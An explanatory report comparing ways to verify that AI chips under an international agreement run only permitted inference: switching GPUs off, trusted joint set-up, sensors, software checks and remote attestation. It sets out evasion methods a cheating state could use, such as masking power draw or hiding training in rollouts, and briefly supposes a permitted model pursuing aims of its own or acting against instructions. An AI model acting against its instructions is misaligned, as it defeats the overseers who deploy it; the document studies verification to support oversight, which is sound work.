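# Software checks on AI chips compared with switching them off or having a trusted party set them up

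## What is being verified, and what are the choices?

Compute verification means checking how a state or a company uses its AI chips. Any agreement to limit AI development needs it, because the parties will usually be rivals, and neither will limit its own development just because the other promises to do the same. Two terms come from computer security. The *prover* owns or runs the chips and must show that it follows the rules. The *verifier* checks the prover's claims and trusts neither the prover nor its machines. In an agreement between two states, each would be both prover and verifier.

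### The chips and their work

Most of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed them to draw images, which takes many small calculations done at once. Neural networks need the same kind of arithmetic, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Each GPU has its own fast memory, and the data it works on must already be there or arrive in time. An AI data centre is a building with thousands of these chips, the cables that join them, and the power and cooling they need.

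The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists reasons why chips are a better point of control than data or algorithms. The most advanced AI needs chips, and the computing used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Inspectors can count chips, which can't be copied like files. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

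The chips do two different jobs, *training* and *inference*. A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights. Training creates or changes these weights. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how far the output is from the target, work out how much each weight contributed to the error, adjust all the weights slightly and repeat with the next batch. During inference, the chips load a finished model, take in a user's request and compute the reply piece by piece, without changing the weights.

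The same GPU can run training or inference, and its owner can switch between them without touching the hardware. The two leave different traces, though. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of companies that rent out computing, found that these companies can tell large-scale training from inference using non-confidential information, most of which they already have. Training also links more chips together. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, estimates that a verifier could monitor inference in self-contained groups of a few hundred chips, whereas a training run may fill a whole cluster. But a cloud company checking an ordinary customer has an easier task than a verifier checking a government that wants to disguise its training.

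### Why a pause might keep inference

The bluntest agreement would require everyone to switch off or destroy their GPUs. A December 2025 research note, presented as unpolished and probably containing major errors, points out that people are attached to their AI assistants, which may also be worth a lot of money. If owners could keep serving an agreed model while all training stopped, each government would give up less by pausing, so a pause might need less political will.

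The note's example of a *permitted model*, one on an agreed list that the prover may run, was Llama 3.3-70b, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights. The author assumed that running it in bulk does no harm, and named two ways this could be false. The model might itself be dangerous, through misuse or because it pursues aims of its own, or the owner might use enormous amounts of inference to write training data for a stronger model. The second case is a problem for any verifier because the chips would be doing exactly what the agreement allows, and the violation would happen later and perhaps somewhere else.

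Interest in such an arrangement has grown in 2026. In July the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In their notes to an interview about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox ask people who understand hardware to build "inference-only retrofit kits" and other verification devices. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, but that is far from a treaty with inspectors, and the tools for such a treaty are not ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that a determined state could get around most of the technical options until research on them makes substantial progress.

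### Three claims that need different evidence

A prover might claim that its chips are idle. It might claim that it did the work it declared, for example that it ran certain prompts through a certain model and got certain replies. Or it might claim that its chips did no work beyond what it declared, a property called *completeness*.

Evidence that declared work is genuine doesn't show that the declaration is complete. Suppose a data centre uses 60 per cent of its capacity for chat requests and declares every one of them truthfully. A verifier who reruns a sample will find each answer genuine, but will learn nothing about the other 40 per cent. A claim that the chips are idle is the simplest claim of completeness, because the prover declares no work at all. It is easier to test because no legitimate work fills the memory or draws power, so anything the verifier finds is suspect. If the prover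 is allowed to run inference, the verifier has to know how much work the chips could have done and subtract the declared work.

Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish between showing that declared uses are accurate and showing that there are no undeclared ones. They add that the declared work must comply with the rules and that the prover must have no secret data centres. Checking compliance is fairly mechanical when the rule is a list of permitted models, because the verifier only has to see whether the model is on it. Switching off, locking down, fencing in and questioning all work only on chips that the verifier has already found, so finding hidden clusters is a matter for chip registries, intelligence services and whistleblowers.

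Baker and colleagues consider only activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A few dozen chips would fall below that threshold, but they will be able to do more as algorithms improve.

### The controls

Four kinds of control compete for the job.

| Control | What happens | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | The owner cuts power to the chips | Site visits and signs of power use and cooling |
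| Trusted set-up | A party the verifier trusts, or both sides jointly, installs the software and locks it | The installers, and whatever keeps the software in place afterwards |
| Physical limits and sensors | Restricted cables confine what the chips can do; meters and monitors record activity | Equipment outside the chips, and its protection against tampering |
| Software checks | The verifier sends computational challenges and examines the replies | Mathematics, and knowledge of how fast the hardware is and how much it can store |

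Switching chips off verifies that they are idle, but it also rules out using them for inference. Trusted set-up aims to make forbidden work impossible, so that there is less to detect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a building-scale version, a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Sensors leave the owner in charge of the machines, but they only take measurements from the outside. A power meter can measure how much energy a chip uses, and a monitor on a cable can record when it communicates, but the Board notes that such devices cannot show what the chip computed.

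The main appeal of software checks is that they might work on existing chips. The obvious alternative is to build verification into new chips. According to the Board, expert estimates for doing so run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

### Where a software check begins and ends

A *software check* here means a test that relies on the correctness and timing of the chip's answers, with no trusted component inside the machine. One way to apply this definition is to ask whether the evidence would still be convincing if the prover had tampered with every part inside the server. The right answer to a sufficiently demanding calculation, delivered before a deadline, might pass this test, but a digital signature from inside the chip would fail because it can be trusted only if the prover cannot reach the secret key.

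By this standard, many proposals described as "software" don't qualify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses the heading "software mechanisms" for audit trails that are difficult to falsify, perhaps using cryptography. Cryptography can stop a prover from rewriting a log afterwards, but it can't show that the log was accurate when the machine wrote it unless some part of the machine can be trusted.

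The same goes for a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that isolates code and signs a statement of which code is running. The verifier depends on the manufacturer and on the chip's resistance to physical attack, and the Board doubts that current versions would withstand attacks by every state. Secure boot, which makes a chip load only approved system software, also belongs in this group. Baker and colleagues treat it as the foundation of their on-chip approach and require that nobody can disable it undetected.

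Some methods fall between software checks and trusted hardware. *Replay* means running a sample of declared computations again to see whether they give the recorded outputs. The recomputation is software, but in Cankaya's design the records come from *network taps*, devices on the cables that fingerprint the data passing through. Memory challenges, in which the verifier asks timed questions about what a machine is storing, often have a trusted part too. In SAGE, one scheme that Cankaya lists, a protected area of the host processor times the GPU, so the timing is done inside the computer under suspicion. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, also work near this boundary. They use timing and memory behaviour because current GPUs provide little trusted information about their own use.

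A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct. It does not reveal the computation's secret inputs, and the verifier can check it without trusting any of the prover's hardware. However, it covers only the work the prover declares. A prover can attach valid proofs to all its declared inference and still train a secret model between those runs.

Even a strict software check depends on some physical facts, so someone will probably have to visit the building. The verifier must know how many chips there are, how much memory each one has, and that no other machine is helping with the answers. According to Cankaya, a test that a machine's memory is full works only if the verifier can rule out help from another server's memory, either by timing the reply or by having someone disconnect the cable.

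### The case against bothering

If inspectors visit the building anyway, they could install the software while they are there. The December 2025 note gives a counter-example of this kind to its own subject. The GPUs would be in a data centre in Greenland, where an American and a Chinese technician would together set up each one as a server for a single known model. Nobody would then need a clever protocol to establish which model the chips run.

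The author concluded that inference-only verification by software was not well motivated as a problem, but studied it anyway in case a related problem was. The author argued that people in the field should make it their first priority to find out whether such a problem exists, and asked them to list concrete properties to verify, each at least as precise as "the owner is doing little memory-intensive work besides inference on this one model".

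The counter-example is strong for chips that both sides are willing to put in a shared building, but weaker for chips already in the prover's own data centres, which hold trade secrets and customers' data. Cankaya assumes, as the worst case, that the verifier is a hostile state that also wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. A prover in that position has good reason to keep foreign technicians away from its servers. It would find a check that needs only questions and answers more attractive, although such a check may not verify enough.

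### A cheater who must stay hidden

A control can be useful without being perfect. Cryptographers have typically designed protocols against either a party that follows the rules or a malicious one that may do anything. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a more realistic opponent, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, define the *deterrence factor* as the minimum probability that the honest parties catch an attempt to cheat, and note that protocols against covert opponents are significantly more efficient than those against fully malicious ones.

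Cankaya applies the idea to states. Cheating does not pay when

*p × C > G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the expected gain. Take some invented numbers. If a secret training run is worth 10 units and exposure would cost 200, any chance of detection above 5 per cent is enough. If the state believes that the run would bring a decisive advantage, worth 100, the chance must exceed 50 per cent. And if the gain is larger than the cost, no verification system can deter the attempt, because *p* cannot exceed 1. So the penalties in an agreement do part of the work, and a weak penalty can waste a very good detector.

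Random sampling can achieve a useful *p* without replaying every record. If 1 per cent of a prover's records are false and the verifier replays 100 of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With 300 replays it is about 95 per cent. These figures assume that replay always exposes a false record. They also exclude undeclared work, which leaves no record to sample.

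Two things lower *p* in practice. First, machines make errors, and a state that knows it can blame a failed check on a random bit flip has less reason to fear failing. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for false alarms beforehand and to agree on an investigation procedure that clearly establishes either malice or malfunction. Second, the prover can practise attacks in secret on a replica of the equipment and then use only those that worked reliably. Several independent layers of detection help against this, since the attacker has to get past all of them every time.

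Baker and colleagues add that a rational prover will cheat on the claim with the weakest evidence behind it, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detecting cheating on that claim. If replay catches 95 per cent of false declarations but the test for undeclared work catches only 10 per cent, the formula should use 10 per cent.

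## What does switching the GPUs off achieve, and what does it give up?

A GPU without electricity can't train anything, whatever its owner has done to the software, so even proposals that would let chips keep working use shutdown as a fallback. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. If the monitoring couldn't give enough assurance that the chips were doing no forbidden work, the owner would have to power them off, and inspectors or other approved methods would have to continually verify that they stayed off.

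*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also treats complete shutdown as the last resort that stays reliable when other checks leave doubt. But it covers only technical feasibility and doesn't model how two rival states would each confirm that the other had shut down.

### Four forms of shutdown

Switching GPUs off can mean anything from cutting the power at a switch to scrapping the hardware. The restart times below are rough estimates based on the work involved, not measurements.

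| Form | What inspectors check | Time to restart | How a restart would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered down in place | Power draw, cooling, heat, backup generators | Minutes to hours | Power use and heat rise |
| Disconnected and sealed | Seals on the power connections, cameras, chip serial numbers | Hours to days | Broken seals and people at the racks, then power and heat |
| Moved to guarded storage | Number and identity of the chips, doors, cameras | Weeks to months | Chips leave the store |
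| Destroyed | The destruction itself and the remains | As long as it takes to get new chips | New chips are bought or made |

Powering down the GPUs in place is the least intrusive option. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a verifier could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw, knowledge of its backup generation and perhaps thermal imaging. Nobody would have to touch a server, which matters to an owner worried about its trade secrets. But the owner can switch the GPUs back on at any time.

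Disconnecting the racks also gives an inspector something to see and seal. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) describes one installation in which an eight-GPU server draws power from distribution units in the rack, which connect to overhead power lines through twist-lock plugs. An inspector there could watch a technician pull the plugs, then seal the sockets. The rack's cooling door is powered by another distribution unit in the same rack, so pulling every plug would stop it too.

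Sealing a large site this way is a big job. If each rack held four servers and had two plugs to seal, 100,000 GPUs would need 6,250 seals. Four such sites would need 25,000, while the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world, according to a figure quoted by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could use far fewer by sealing the building's main switches, as long as nothing else in the building is worth running. This is why Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI chips with other important computers. The draft treaty also asks states to avoid mixing them, but mainly because separation makes it easier to verify what the AI chips are doing.

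Storage is even easier to check. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips stacked on a table are plainly not in use, because they need racks, cooling and network equipment to work. But moving chips into storage gives the owner a chance to divert some. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and lets inspectors observe it. They would also have to compare serial numbers with a register. An owner could put a copied serial number on a dead chip, so inspectors might want to pick some chips at random and test them under supervision.

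The draft treaty counts broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, and it forbids salvaging parts without permission. Destruction gives the longest delay, but the owner can't undo it if the agreement collapses or if someone later invents a good way to verify inference. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and decided that the extra delay did not clearly justify it.

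### How much delay is enough?

The delay matters because a state might attempt a *breakout*, meaning that it openly or secretly abandons the agreement and tries to finish training a model before anyone can stop it. Restarting the GPUs is only the first step, and the state must then train the model.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit above which their treaty bans training. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 100,000 chips about 12 days, or longer in practice because big clusters lose some efficiency.

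The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Inspectors might well arrive during a 12-day run, but governments would then have only days to agree on a response. Guarded storage could add weeks or months to that time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states decommissioned both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

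### One per cent of 100,000 GPUs

A site can be inactive with its GPUs still switched on. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 servers of eight, promises to leave them idle but secretly runs 1 per cent of them. This would be worth catching because 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days.

Scher and Thiergart estimate from the manufacturer's data sheet that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts at full load. Measured loads are lower. The highest average in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) was 7.79 kilowatts for an eight-GPU server during training, or 97 megawatts for all 100,000 GPUs.

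Idle servers still use a good deal of power. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), each idle H100 drew 72.5 watts, so 100,000 of them would draw 7.25 megawatts. The servers' processors, memory and fans also use power. The two ordinary servers in *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) drew 54 and 66 per cent of their maximum power while idle, with the larger one drawing about 250 watts. Adding 250 watts for each eight-GPU server, which is probably too low, brings the total to just over 10 megawatts before cooling.

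| State of the other 99,000 GPUs | Draw of all servers before the cheating | Added by running 1,000 GPUs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 97 MW | 0.9 MW | 0.9% |
| Idle | 10 MW | 0.9 MW | 8% |
| Power cut at the rack | 0 MW | 1.0 MW | From nothing |

At a busy site, normal variations in power use would hide the extra load. Scher and Thiergart cite the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which made power use across the data centre jump by tens of megawatts.

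The owner of an idle site could hide an 8 per cent rise in power use by switching off idle servers. Each secretly running server adds about 7 kilowatts and each idle server switched off saves about 0.8, so by switching off some 1,050 idle servers, the owner could run 125 at full power without changing the reading at the site's main meter. Meters on every rack would expose this, but the two sides would then have to agree on how much power an idle rack should use, and the owner would have good reason to argue for a high figure.

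When the power is cut at the rack, a power meter there should read zero, whatever the chip model or software version. The owner could still power the secret servers from another source, since a single large diesel generator can produce a megawatt. Inspectors would have to look for generators, batteries and hidden cables, and for a megawatt of heat leaving the building.

### The reactor precedent

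If GPUs were switched off at the rack, an inspector would not have to interpret what working chips were doing. A 1997 agreement between the United States and Russia gave reactor monitors the same advantage. The two countries agreed to stop producing plutonium for weapons in the reactors they had built for that purpose, and not to restart the 24 that had already shut down, 14 American and 10 Russian. Monitors from each country could visit the other's reactors to confirm that they were still shut down, and seals would reveal tampering between visits.

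Three Russian reactors were still running, and they also supplied heat and electricity to nearby cities. The original plan was to convert them to stop making weapons-grade plutonium. That plan failed, and the two governments agreed to replace the reactors with conventional power plants. The last of the three closed in 2010, thirteen years after the original agreement. So even though both governments wanted a shutdown, it was delayed for years because people depended on the reactors for a legitimate use.

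In other ways the comparison makes AI shutdown look easier than it is. One person can carry a GPU out of a building, which nobody can do with a production reactor. Inspectors can measure the plutonium that a reactor produces, but a secret training run produces a file that its owner can copy. Neither military still needed the 24 old reactors, whereas the GPUs may be their owner's most valuable equipment.

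The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is limited as a model in a similar way. Scher and colleagues write that inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years, and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles big enough to hold a missile. Inspectors looking for GPUs would have to search much smaller vehicles, and probably bags.

### Is permitted inference harmless?

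Switching the GPUs off stops inference as well as training. Stopping inference is purely a loss if the inference is harmless, which is the assumption in the December 2025 note for Llama 3.3-70b. If the inference is harmful, stopping it is part of the benefit.

The first concern is *generated training data*. If each of 100,000 GPUs produced 500 tokens (word fragments) a second, a cautious guess for a model of this size, the site would write about 4 trillion tokens a day. An owner could keep only the mathematical proofs and computer programs that pass an automatic check and use them to train a better model. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) lists distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, among the ways around limits on training compute, and observes that no jurisdiction he surveyed has an independent technical means of ruling them out. But the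 data are useless without chips to train on. If every known GPU is either off or confined to inference, the danger comes from a hidden cluster, or from a state that stores the data until it is ready to leave the agreement.

Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference less clear. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make the successful ones more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary inference, so an owner could generate them openly on a large site and update the weights secretly on a small one. But the next round of rollouts should come from the updated model, which is not on the permitted list. If the verifier can establish exactly which weights the large site is running, the owner can collect rollouts only from the original model, which are still useful but far less so than a full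 cycle of attempts and updates. If the verifier can establish only that the site is doing some kind of inference, the owner can run the whole cycle.

Preventing misuse is a fairly weak argument for shutdown, because Llama 3.3's weights are already public and someone who wants its help with a crime needs only a few GPUs, not a data centre. Scher and colleagues concede that it isn't feasible to stop people from using models that are already public. A large site matters more when the attacker is a state that wants to run thousands of copies at once, for example to look for weaknesses in computer networks. The verifier would find this misuse hard to detect, because the model would be on the list and only the requests would be objectionable.

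The model could still act against its instructions. An old model that millions of people have used at least has a long record to examine, and freezing its weights prevents new training from making it worse. This is reassuring about Llama 3.3, but much less so about a recent model that can work alone for hours. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement can't justify a list that includes the newest ones. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work, such as AI research.

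### When inference adds capability

The assumption in all these arguments is that a permitted model has a fixed level of ability. Ansari (2026) disputes this in *Beyond Training*. A model can do better without any change to its weights. It can make many attempts at a problem or reason for longer before answering, sometimes using an amount of computing comparable to a small training run. Developers can also surround it with *scaffolding*, software that gives it tools and a lasting memory and lets it work through a task in repeated steps.

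Ansari suggests that a capability that would need 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a system that uses more inference. The figures are illustrative, not measured, but the lower one happens to equal the draft treaty's ceiling. If he is roughly right, a list of permitted models wouldn't be enough, and the agreement would also have to limit how much inference each model may do and perhaps which tools it may use.

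Enforcing such limits on a government would be difficult. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Commercial technology exists today for fifteen of them, but he judges none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are mostly his own judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was slightly more pessimistic about the other two.

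The case for leaving inference on is strongest when the model is older and has a long public record, its owner runs it only in limited amounts, and the verifier can check its exact weights. The further an agreement moves from those conditions, the stronger the case for switching the chips off.

### Chips that are somewhere else

Shutdown doesn't affect GPUs at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that size. Ten megawatts is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. The 1,000 GPUs in the example above would draw about a megawatt. In a building of their own, they would need only air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets.

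These results are for sites that nobody has tried to disguise. If someone did try to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may know more than researchers using public information. Still, even if the shutdown of declared sites were perfectly verified, a cheater could be left with a secret cluster and no competition. This is a reason for the verifier to count the chips at a sealed site as carefully as it checks their power.

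### The work that stops

Shutdown ends useful work as well as dangerous work for everyone who keeps the agreement. Besides the lost income, hospitals, companies and individuals would lose services they may rely on. To avoid this, the draft treaty allows for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and lets existing AI services continue under monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that an owner could switch off part of a site and leave the rest running. This preserves some services and reduces what a cheater could do with the remaining chips. Under the draft treaty, chips go off only when monitoring can't establish what they are doing, which also gives the owner a reason to accept closer inspection. But the verifier still has to find out what the running chips are doing, and switching off the others doesn't reveal this.

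## Can a trusted party set up the software instead?

If some GPUs are to stay on, the most direct way to know what they run is to be there when someone installs the software. In the Greenland proposal, an American and a Chinese technician would set up each server together. This would also rule out undeclared work, because the servers could run only Llama 3.3-70b.

The technicians' visit is only one step of several, though, and some of the other steps need trust that lasts for years.

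### From an empty building to a locked server

The two sides must first choose a site. Greenland stands for any place that neither of them controls, but it belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, an American ally, so China might ask for somewhere else. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a neutral data centre that a third state or an international institution runs while both sides inspect and monitor it. In normal operation, nothing goes in or out unless both agree. They think construction could plausibly start immediately, but that there is no publicly known way to secure such a site against the most capable states. Both sides must also trust the host not to seize the chips for as long as they are there.

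Next, they have to agree on exactly what the servers will run. The model is easy to agree on. Llama's weights are a public file of about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, and each side can compute a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number. The software around the model takes more work to agree on. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the stripped-down packages that companies use for private AI services. They contain an operating-system kernel, a start-up program, the application and little else. They have no command line or remote login, so an operator has fewer ways to change anything later.

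The agreed package must include every setting that affects what the server does. A single start-up option might load a different model, and the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized unrecorded settings of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. For as long as a version is in use, each side has to trust that its own reviewers found the dangerous flaws in it. Nvidia's GPU drivers are proprietary, so either Nvidia would have to show both governments the source code or China would have to accept an American company's file without reading the code.

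Reviewing the source code doesn't help if the installed file was built from different code. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into the file that the machine runs. Two builds of the same source often differ even when nobody has tampered with them, for example because the compiler writes the date into the file. A *reproducible build* removes these differences by fixing every input, including the compiler and the libraries, by version and hash. The Americans and the Chinese can then each build the package on their own machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, neither side has slipped anything in, and they only have to trust the inputs they share, such as the compiler. Fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm, and Gloria Z notes that many projects rely on a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions instead. That is unlikely to satisfy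 China, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft, an American company.

The mixed pairs can now go from server to server. Each technician brings a copy of the package and a hash-checking device from their own country. Together they wipe the server's storage, write the package, read it back, compare the hashes, restart the machine and seal the case. The two governments have to trust that, during the half-hour each server takes, neither technician can make a swap while the other is watching, and that nobody has bribed both. Reading the package back is useful only if the server's firmware, the low-level code that came with its parts, returns what is actually in storage, so the governments also have to trust the factories that made those parts.

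Then the boot process must be locked so that the package stays in place. When a server starts, a small program built into the chip loads the firmware, which loads further software in stages up to the operating system and the model. Under secure boot, each stage checks a digital signature on the next and halts if the signature is wrong. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a rule that lets the machine accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. With two rivals, both would have to sign. Secure boot can also reject old versions, which prevents anyone from reinstalling a package with a known flaw.

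Existing GPUs accept firmware signed by their manufacturer, not by two governments, so this lock needs the manufacturer's help. It also has to hold for the whole life of the server. An attacker with the right equipment and time alone with the server can sometimes load unauthorised firmware by disturbing the power supply during the signature check.

This is why someone has to guard the machines. Harack and colleagues expect that many inspectors would be needed at first and could then return for repairs, random checks and challenges, with cameras and other sensors covering the time in between. These sensors can detect someone opening a rack without revealing anything about the computation. Guarding is the most demanding step because it needs honest people and working sensors at every hour for years, while installation needs two honest people for half an hour.

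After every repair or update, the two sides must return to an earlier step. A new circuit board comes with its own firmware, which they must check before resealing the case. A new software version must be reviewed, built and signed.

### Staffing a million GPUs

Suppose the site has a million GPUs in eight-GPU servers, which makes 125,000 servers. If a pair needs 30 minutes per server, which is assumed rather than measured, the work takes 62,500 pair-hours. Assume each pair works on one server at a time and spends 150 hours a month at the racks.

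For repairs, Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s gives a rough guide. Petrie and Aarne recount that it suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. At that rate, a million GPUs would have up to 420 hardware faults a day. If each needs a half-hour visit, which is another assumption, the work looks like this:

| Job | Pair-hours | Pairs needed |
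|---|---|---|
| First installation, spread over a year | 62,500 in total | 35 |
| First installation, finished in a month | 62,500 in total | 417 |
| Updating every server by hand each month | 62,500 a month | 417 |
| Repair visits | Up to 6,400 a month | Up to 43 |

Monthly updates by hand would take 750,000 pair-hours a year, or the work of more than 415 pairs of technicians. Two governments could manage that at a site drawing about a gigawatt. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each server takes half an hour. If a pair needed two hours because they had to open every server and compare its parts with reference photographs, monthly updates would need almost 1,700 pairs. A pair that could start the installation on four servers at once might need only a quarter of the time.

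The governments could also sign one update a month and send it over the network, so technicians would only need to visit for repairs. But the verifier would then rely on secure boot instead of its own technician, and a flaw in secure boot could affect every server at once. A sensible compromise might be to send most updates remotely and have pairs of technicians reinstall the software by hand on a random sample of servers.

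### Who could be the trusted party?

Mixed pairs are one candidate. The others are a neutral body and the cloud company that already runs the machines.

| Trusted party | Reason to believe it | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed national teams | The verifier's own people are present | Each team may learn the other side's secrets | Two rival states |
| Neutral state or international body | It gains little by helping either side to cheat | Both rivals must accept it, and either may infiltrate it | Agreements among several states |
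| Cloud provider under domestic law | It controls the servers and faces penalties at home | Its government can order it to deceive foreigners | A state regulating its own companies |

A cloud provider is the cheapest choice of trusted party because its staff already install software on the servers. Petrie and Aarne think such companies could serve as trusted intermediaries for domestic regulation. In a treaty between rival countries, however, the provider would be vouching for its own government, which could pressure it with fines, closure or appeals to patriotism.

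If the rivals can find a neutral body, they avoid this problem. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, consider it extremely difficult to find or create an institution that every major power would trust with inspection and enforcement. But here the body would only have to install a file whose hash everyone knows and prevent unauthorised access, which is a much narrower task than judging a country's whole AI programme. Harack and colleagues consider international institutions most useful for complicated arrangements among three or more states. Two states could use mixed teams instead.

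Verifiers and provers have conflicting interests over who does the checking. Verifiers will generally prefer to check directly because that gives them better information, while provers will prefer to go through a domestic agency that can keep the verifier away from secrets. Mixed pairs are the most intrusive form of direct checking.

### Objections to the shared site

The technicians might install the right software on the wrong hardware. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Testing one chip doesn't prove that the next one is the same. The two sides could watch the chips being designed and made, but manufacturers such as TSMC and designers such as Nvidia would resist exposing their trade secrets. China would have reason to fear a hidden function in an American design,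 and the United States to fear tampering after delivery.

How much this matters depends on what the hidden change has to achieve. A single altered chip might be enough to steal data. But a secret training run needs many altered chips, so a random sample has a good chance of finding one, as with false records. If 1 per cent of the chips were altered, a sample of 300 would probably include at least one. Destroying 300 chips to examine them would be a small loss for a site that size. The examination is the weak point, because Harack and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could map such a chip layer by layer. Still, an altered chip would also have to receive training data and send out the finished weights through a building that both sides are watching.

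Seizure by the host state is harder to prevent. Its soldiers can take over the building despite the treaty, and they would then have as long as they need to try to break the locks on the machines. The parties could make seizure less attractive by choosing a host with no advanced AI industry, dividing the chips among several countries, or keeping the ability to wipe or destroy the equipment remotely. The last option is itself risky because either party could use it to destroy the other's property.

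The threat of losing the chips can also strengthen an agreement. A state with half its chips in Greenland can't leave the treaty without losing computing power. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could move chips to neutral territory gradually and at the same pace, so that each always has about as much to lose as the other.

Secrecy is a more serious objection for some models than for others. Llama's weights are public, so nobody needs to hide them from the technicians. A company serving its own unpublished model would be putting the weights, its most valuable file, in a building staffed partly by a rival state. User prompts are private in both cases. The agreed software could keep each prompt encrypted until it is inside the server and store nothing afterwards, and both sides could confirm this in the code they review. That would protect users against a curious technician, but not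 against a state that can read the server's memory.

Owners may refuse to send their chips abroad. They have already paid for buildings, power and cooling at home, and no government likes a foreign host controlling part of its computing power. The technicians could go to the chips instead. The scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues includes data centres on the prover's own territory, with a smaller neutral site for checking records of their work. The software steps would be the same as in Greenland, but the prover would own the building and employ most of its staff, so guarding the servers would depend much more on seals, sensors and surprise visits.

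### Trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments could replace many of the technicians' visits because they let a verifier check from a distance which software a machine has loaded, a process called *remote attestation*.

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip and keeps a certificate for it.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and adds the hash to a record that the software can't rewrite.
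3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs the record together with the number, using a key that its built-in secret key has certified.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the record with the hash from the reproducible build.

Nvidia's H100 has its own key and can produce such a report alongside the one from the server's main processor. The two chips can also encrypt the data that passes between them. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs for private AI services built on the same principle, and Gloria Z argues that governments could reuse much of this work. These companies want to prove to customers that they can't read their chats, but the same kind of report could give a treaty verifier evidence that the server runs only the agreed model.

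A signature can be trusted only if the keys behind it are well controlled. AMD, Intel and Nvidia create or certify the keys for their chips. Anyone who obtained a chip's key, or could get a false one certified, could produce a valid report about any software without having the chip. All three companies are American, so China would have to trust that the US government had never asked them for help.

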